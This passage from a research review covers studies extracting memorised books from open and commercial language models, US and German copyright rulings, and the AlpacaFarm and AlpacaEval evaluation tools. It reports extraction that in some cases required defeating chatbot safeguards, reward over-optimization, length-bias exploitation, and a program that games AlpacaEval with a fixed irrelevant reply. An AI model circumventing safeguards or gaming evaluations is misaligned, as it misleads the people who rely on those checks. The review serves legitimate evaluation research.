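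Li and colleagues hoped that better safeguards would keep courts away from two extremes. If courts allowed all generative AI regardless of infringement, authors and artists could lose income. If courts required licences for almost all training data, only companies like YouTube and Facebook that already held vast collections of data might be able to train strong models.

The group conceded that a model could stay within fair use and still do harm. Some artists claim a moral right to keep their work out of training data, whatever the effect on sales, and some communities object to losing control of their cultural heritage. A model that copies no one's work could still take jobs from writers and illustrators. The group thought fair use offered them little help because its fourth factor counts harm from infringement, not from lawful competition. The group mentioned statutory licensing and redistribution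 through taxes as possible remedies but left both to others.

### Later extraction studies

Lemley and Liang returned to memorisation with another group in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025), which tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token on average. In books published after a model was trained, almost the only passages extracted were copyright notices and famous quotations.

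Most models had memorised little of most books, in line with the 2023 results for random excerpts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers used it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel.

This result reopened a question that Henderson and colleagues had set aside. If a model's parameters contain most of a novel, the model itself may count as a copy, and a company that lets people download the model may be distributing the book. Cooper and colleagues thought this was possible for some books and some models, though fair use might still protect the developer.

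Commercial chatbots have safeguards that freely downloadable models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in 2025 and counted only matching passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to defeat their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

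In 2023, Henderson and colleagues found that models were unlikely to reproduce long books in full, partly because they could process only a few thousand words at a time. By 2025, this was no longer true for the most famous books, which bears out their warning about more capable models. They also said that precautions could contain the risk, and GPT-4.1's refusal to continue after the first chapter gives that some support.

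### The courts since 2025

Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence presented, but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in neither case offered convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The lack of evidence is unsurprising for *Sandman Slim*, a book by the lead plaintiff against Meta, because Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of it from any model.

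These rulings fit the group's view that outputs similar to the copyrighted works would weaken a fair use defence, although neither judge had to decide a case with such outputs. Chhabria departs from the paper on the fourth factor. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied anything. Alsup rejected a similar argument.

The largest known payment was for pirated books rather than model outputs. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Henderson and colleagues had noted that Books3, a widely used collection, came from a pirate source, but they left the liability of those who gather data to other work. A developer who followed only their advice on outputs would still have been exposed to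 this kind of claim.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued what Law360 described as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, did not involve a generative model. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair, stressing that ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

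Henderson and colleagues had named search engines as a likely example of fair use, but only if the product served a different purpose and market from its sources. ROSS did not meet that condition, and the ruling shows that a model can lose the defence without generating anything. Commentators disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, presented it as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use.

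A German court went further in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. It held that both a model's outputs and the text memorised in its parameters can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it.

The combined US suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft may test the paper's main claim more directly than the California cases did. The New York Times based part of its complaint on examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Authors Alliance reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) that the suits were still pending in November 2026.

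## Language models in place of human raters: AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, 2023 onward

In May 2023, two months after releasing Alpaca, Li and others in the same group turned to the cost of pairwise feedback, in which people choose between two answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented a simulator in which language models make these choices instead. Yann Dubois, Li, Rohan Taori and Tianyi Zhang were equal first authors, listed in random order.

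The group mainly wanted researchers to be able to compare training methods cheaply using simulated feedback. Once they knew which methods worked, they could pay people for the feedback to train a real model. The simulator therefore had to rank methods as people would, even if the models trained in it were poor assistants.

### How the simulator works

The group first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's instructions and their answers. The resulting model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and the raters judged each pair. The group set aside a further 20,000 instructions, without feedback, for methods such as reinforcement learning.

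Each of the 13 simulated annotators is a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003. The prompts differ in format and worked examples, and one GPT-4 annotator has instructions to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. The program shuffles the order of the two answers because the models tended to choose whichever came first.

People are also inconsistent, so the program reverses 25% of the choices used for training, at random. Suppose an annotator agrees with people 65% of the time. After the flips, it agrees if it was right and its choice stood, or if it was wrong and the program reversed it:

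0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575.

The noise lowers agreement to 57.5%. An answer that the annotators would prefer with probability p wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. This is closer to one half than p but on the same side, so the noise weakens preferences without reversing them. The group left the noise out when evaluating models because it would have brought the win rates closer together without changing their order.

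To test the models, the group took 805 instructions from five public datasets, mixed to resemble the requests people had typed into the Alpaca demo. The group could not publish the demo requests. Win rates on the public set closely tracked win rates on 200 of the real requests (r² = 0.97).

AlpacaFarm also includes code for seven ways of learning from comparisons. Three use the comparisons directly. Binary FeedME fine-tunes the model on the preferred answers. Binary reward conditioning trains the model on both answers, each labeled good or bad, then prompts it for a good one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

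The other four methods train a reward model first. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers to a request and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on such winners, and Quark repeatedly fine-tunes it on its highest-scoring answers. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. It adjusts the model to maximise the average of

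r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)),

where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model gives to answer y on instruction x, and p₀ is the probability before PPO began. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### Did the rankings match?

On individual comparisons, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time, which shows how often people disagree about these answers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with it 68% of the time. The human majority was not entirely independent of GPT-4, because the group had dropped a crowdworker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

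Crowdworkers cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while simulated annotators cost $12. The added noise lowers the simulated cost to $6, because reversing a quarter of the choices is equivalent to making half of them at random, which costs nothing.

The main test was whether the simulator ranked whole methods correctly. The group trained models on simulated feedback and had simulated annotators judge them, then repeated the process with human feedback and human judges. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, in per cent.

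| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. However, four of these models came from OpenAI or Meta, and GPT-4 is easy to rank above a raw LLaMA. Among the six models that the group trained, one neighbouring pair is swapped, which gives a correlation of 0.94. A second such swap would have lowered it to 0.89. The simulated scores of the last two of the six differ by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7 on each.

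The abstract overstates the size of this test. It reports training and evaluating eleven models on human feedback, but the paper gives human win rates for only ten. Only four of those (PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and binary FeedME) were trained on the human comparisons. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation but has no human result. The group did not test Quark or reward conditioning with people because both had done badly in simulation.

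The simulator did identify PPO as the best of the four. It was less reliable at judging how good each model was. It ranked ChatGPT well above PPO, while people ranked PPO slightly higher. Dubois, Li and their coauthors did not believe their small model was better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both human and simulated raters preferred long answers.

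### Noisy raters and over-optimization

If a developer trains a language model against a reward model for too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a problem called over-optimization. The group saw this with human feedback, where win rates rose and then fell. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n did best with about 16 answers to choose from.

Training on the noisy simulated annotators produced the same rise and fall. When training used a single GPT-4 prompt, which gave the same verdict each time, win rates kept climbing, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have picked the wrong method and trained for too long.

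The group attributed over-optimization to inconsistent choices, which they said make the reward model worse and give the language model more errors to exploit. A single choice differed from the majority of repeated choices 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy annotators and 10% for GPT-4. Random flips mattered more than variety among annotators, and even the pool of 13 annotators did not produce over-optimization without them.

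This is good evidence that noise can cause over-optimization, but weaker evidence that it did so with human raters. The group tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization, so the simulation resembles the human results partly by design. People may also disagree because their tastes differ, which independent random flips do not capture.

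The annotator noise that made the simulator more realistic also made it less useful for training models. When people judged the trained models, PPO trained on the noisy annotators won 43% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, against 44% for the model before PPO, although in simulation PPO had appeared to raise the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 annotator won 50%, and PPO trained on human feedback won 55%. The noisy annotators are therefore useful for choosing a method, but a consistent annotator is better for training a model that people will use.

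Even the gains that people saw may be due in large part to style. PPO on human feedback lengthened the average answer from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Both also favoured lists. Longer answers also left more room for made-up claims. When asked who made Berlin, the model trained on simulated feedback wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The group could not tell whether any of the methods had made the models more knowledgeable or accurate.

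They listed other limits. The instructions were simple and involved no follow-up questions, and every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B. The human feedback came from only 16 people by one count in the paper and 13 by another. The best β was 0.02 for human feedback but 0.002 for simulated feedback, so settings did not transfer well. The simulator also assumes access to a model much stronger than the one in training, which the developer of the strongest model does not have.

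### AlpacaEval

The group also turned the evaluation part of AlpacaFarm into a public tool and leaderboard, AlpacaEval, with Li as the first-named author. It sends a model the 805 instructions and pairs each answer with one from a reference model. A judge, originally GPT-4, sees the two answers in random order and picks the better one. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with identical answers counting as half a win. The first version used text-davinci-003 as the reference. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge, and counts the probability the judge gives each answer instead of a win or loss.

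AlpacaEval uses a single, consistent judge because a benchmark needs repeatable results, whereas AlpacaFarm needed simulated raters as inconsistent as people. The group tested the judge on about 650 instructions, each with four human judgements. The original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single crowdworker measured against the majority of the other three.

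That does not make GPT-4 a better judge than a person. Predicting a majority favors a consistent judge, because an individual's occasional odd choices count against them. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%, so much of the agreement between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers could reflect a shared preference for longer answers.

When one answer was clearly longer, the GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. AlpacaEval's documentation suggests that the human figure may reflect how the group collected judgements more than what people want. It also warns that model judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and tend to favour models similar to themselves. The documentation advises against using AlpacaEval to decide whether to release a model, partly because it does not measure harm.

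### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers became a larger problem as developers competed for places on its leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-4 Turbo scored against its ordinary answers when its instructions changed. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Li helped maintain AlpacaEval but was not an author of this paper.

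Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fitted this formula to the judge's past choices, with σ the same function as in a reward model:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the general quality of model m relative to the reference b. In the middle term, ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other, with γ_x measuring the difficulty of instruction x. The corrected win rate is the average probability over all the instructions with ΔL set to zero.

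After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the ranking. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

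The corrected win rate could still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction also does not address self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favor its own outputs, although the effect looked small in a limited check. As judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral each placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

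A deliberate attack distorted the scores far more. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, made a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Its length-corrected win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best model that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified at the time. AlpacaEval's high correlation with human rankings therefore applies to models built to answer the question, and does not prevent a determined developer from cheating.

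Li's later work with Hashimoto used language models to stand in for readers as well as raters. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to include levels of confidence with its claims. They used reinforcement learning to reward text that helped a simulated reader assign accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions. Compared with versions trained only for factual accuracy, the model's stated confidence more closely matched how often its claims were right, and its accuracy was similar or better. These results also held with human readers.

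### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

Development of AlpacaEval seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, lists the last change to its code as 27 December 2024, and *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a profile on the AI tool tracker Beam, classes the project as stale. These records don't measure use, and researchers can still run the code. But its default baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from 2023, so the benchmark is poorly suited to distinguishing between today's strongest models.

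The practice of using models as judges has spread much further. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models available by April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert judgements, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. The researchers argued that this figure flatters the judges, and preferred Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

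κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance does not seem to explain the whole gap, however. With p_e at one third, the value they give, the 84.9% agreement of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would correspond to a kappa of 0.77, but they report 0.51. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and kappa probably includes them.

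On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they found that OpenAI's models improved from a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were almost level, at 0.45 and 0.46. Newer judges are thus much better at identifying a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people will like. Disagreement among people may limit how well any judge can predict their preferences.

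Length had very little effect on these judges' verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, although Norman and colleagues tested only one style of prompt. The order of the answers still affected some judges. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet favoured one position in about 69% of cases. Shuffling the answers, as AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval do, stops this bias from helping a particular model but does not improve the individual verdicts.

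Consistent verdicts can also differ widely from human ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small judges were highly consistent but correlated only weakly with a human panel. It also cites evidence that several small judges from different model families can follow human ratings better than one large judge. Such panels are limited because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators all ran on models from one company.

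Shared errors matter more when a model's choices become training data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each prompt and compared its rankings with those of two other models. The rank correlations were 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so each model ordered about three in four pairs of answers the same way as GPT-4.1. Agreement exceeded 99% on the clearest cases, where GPT-4.1 had ranked an answer with the bias under study first and an unbiased one last. The researchers took this as a sign of reliability, but the models would also agree if they all shared a preference that people don't have.
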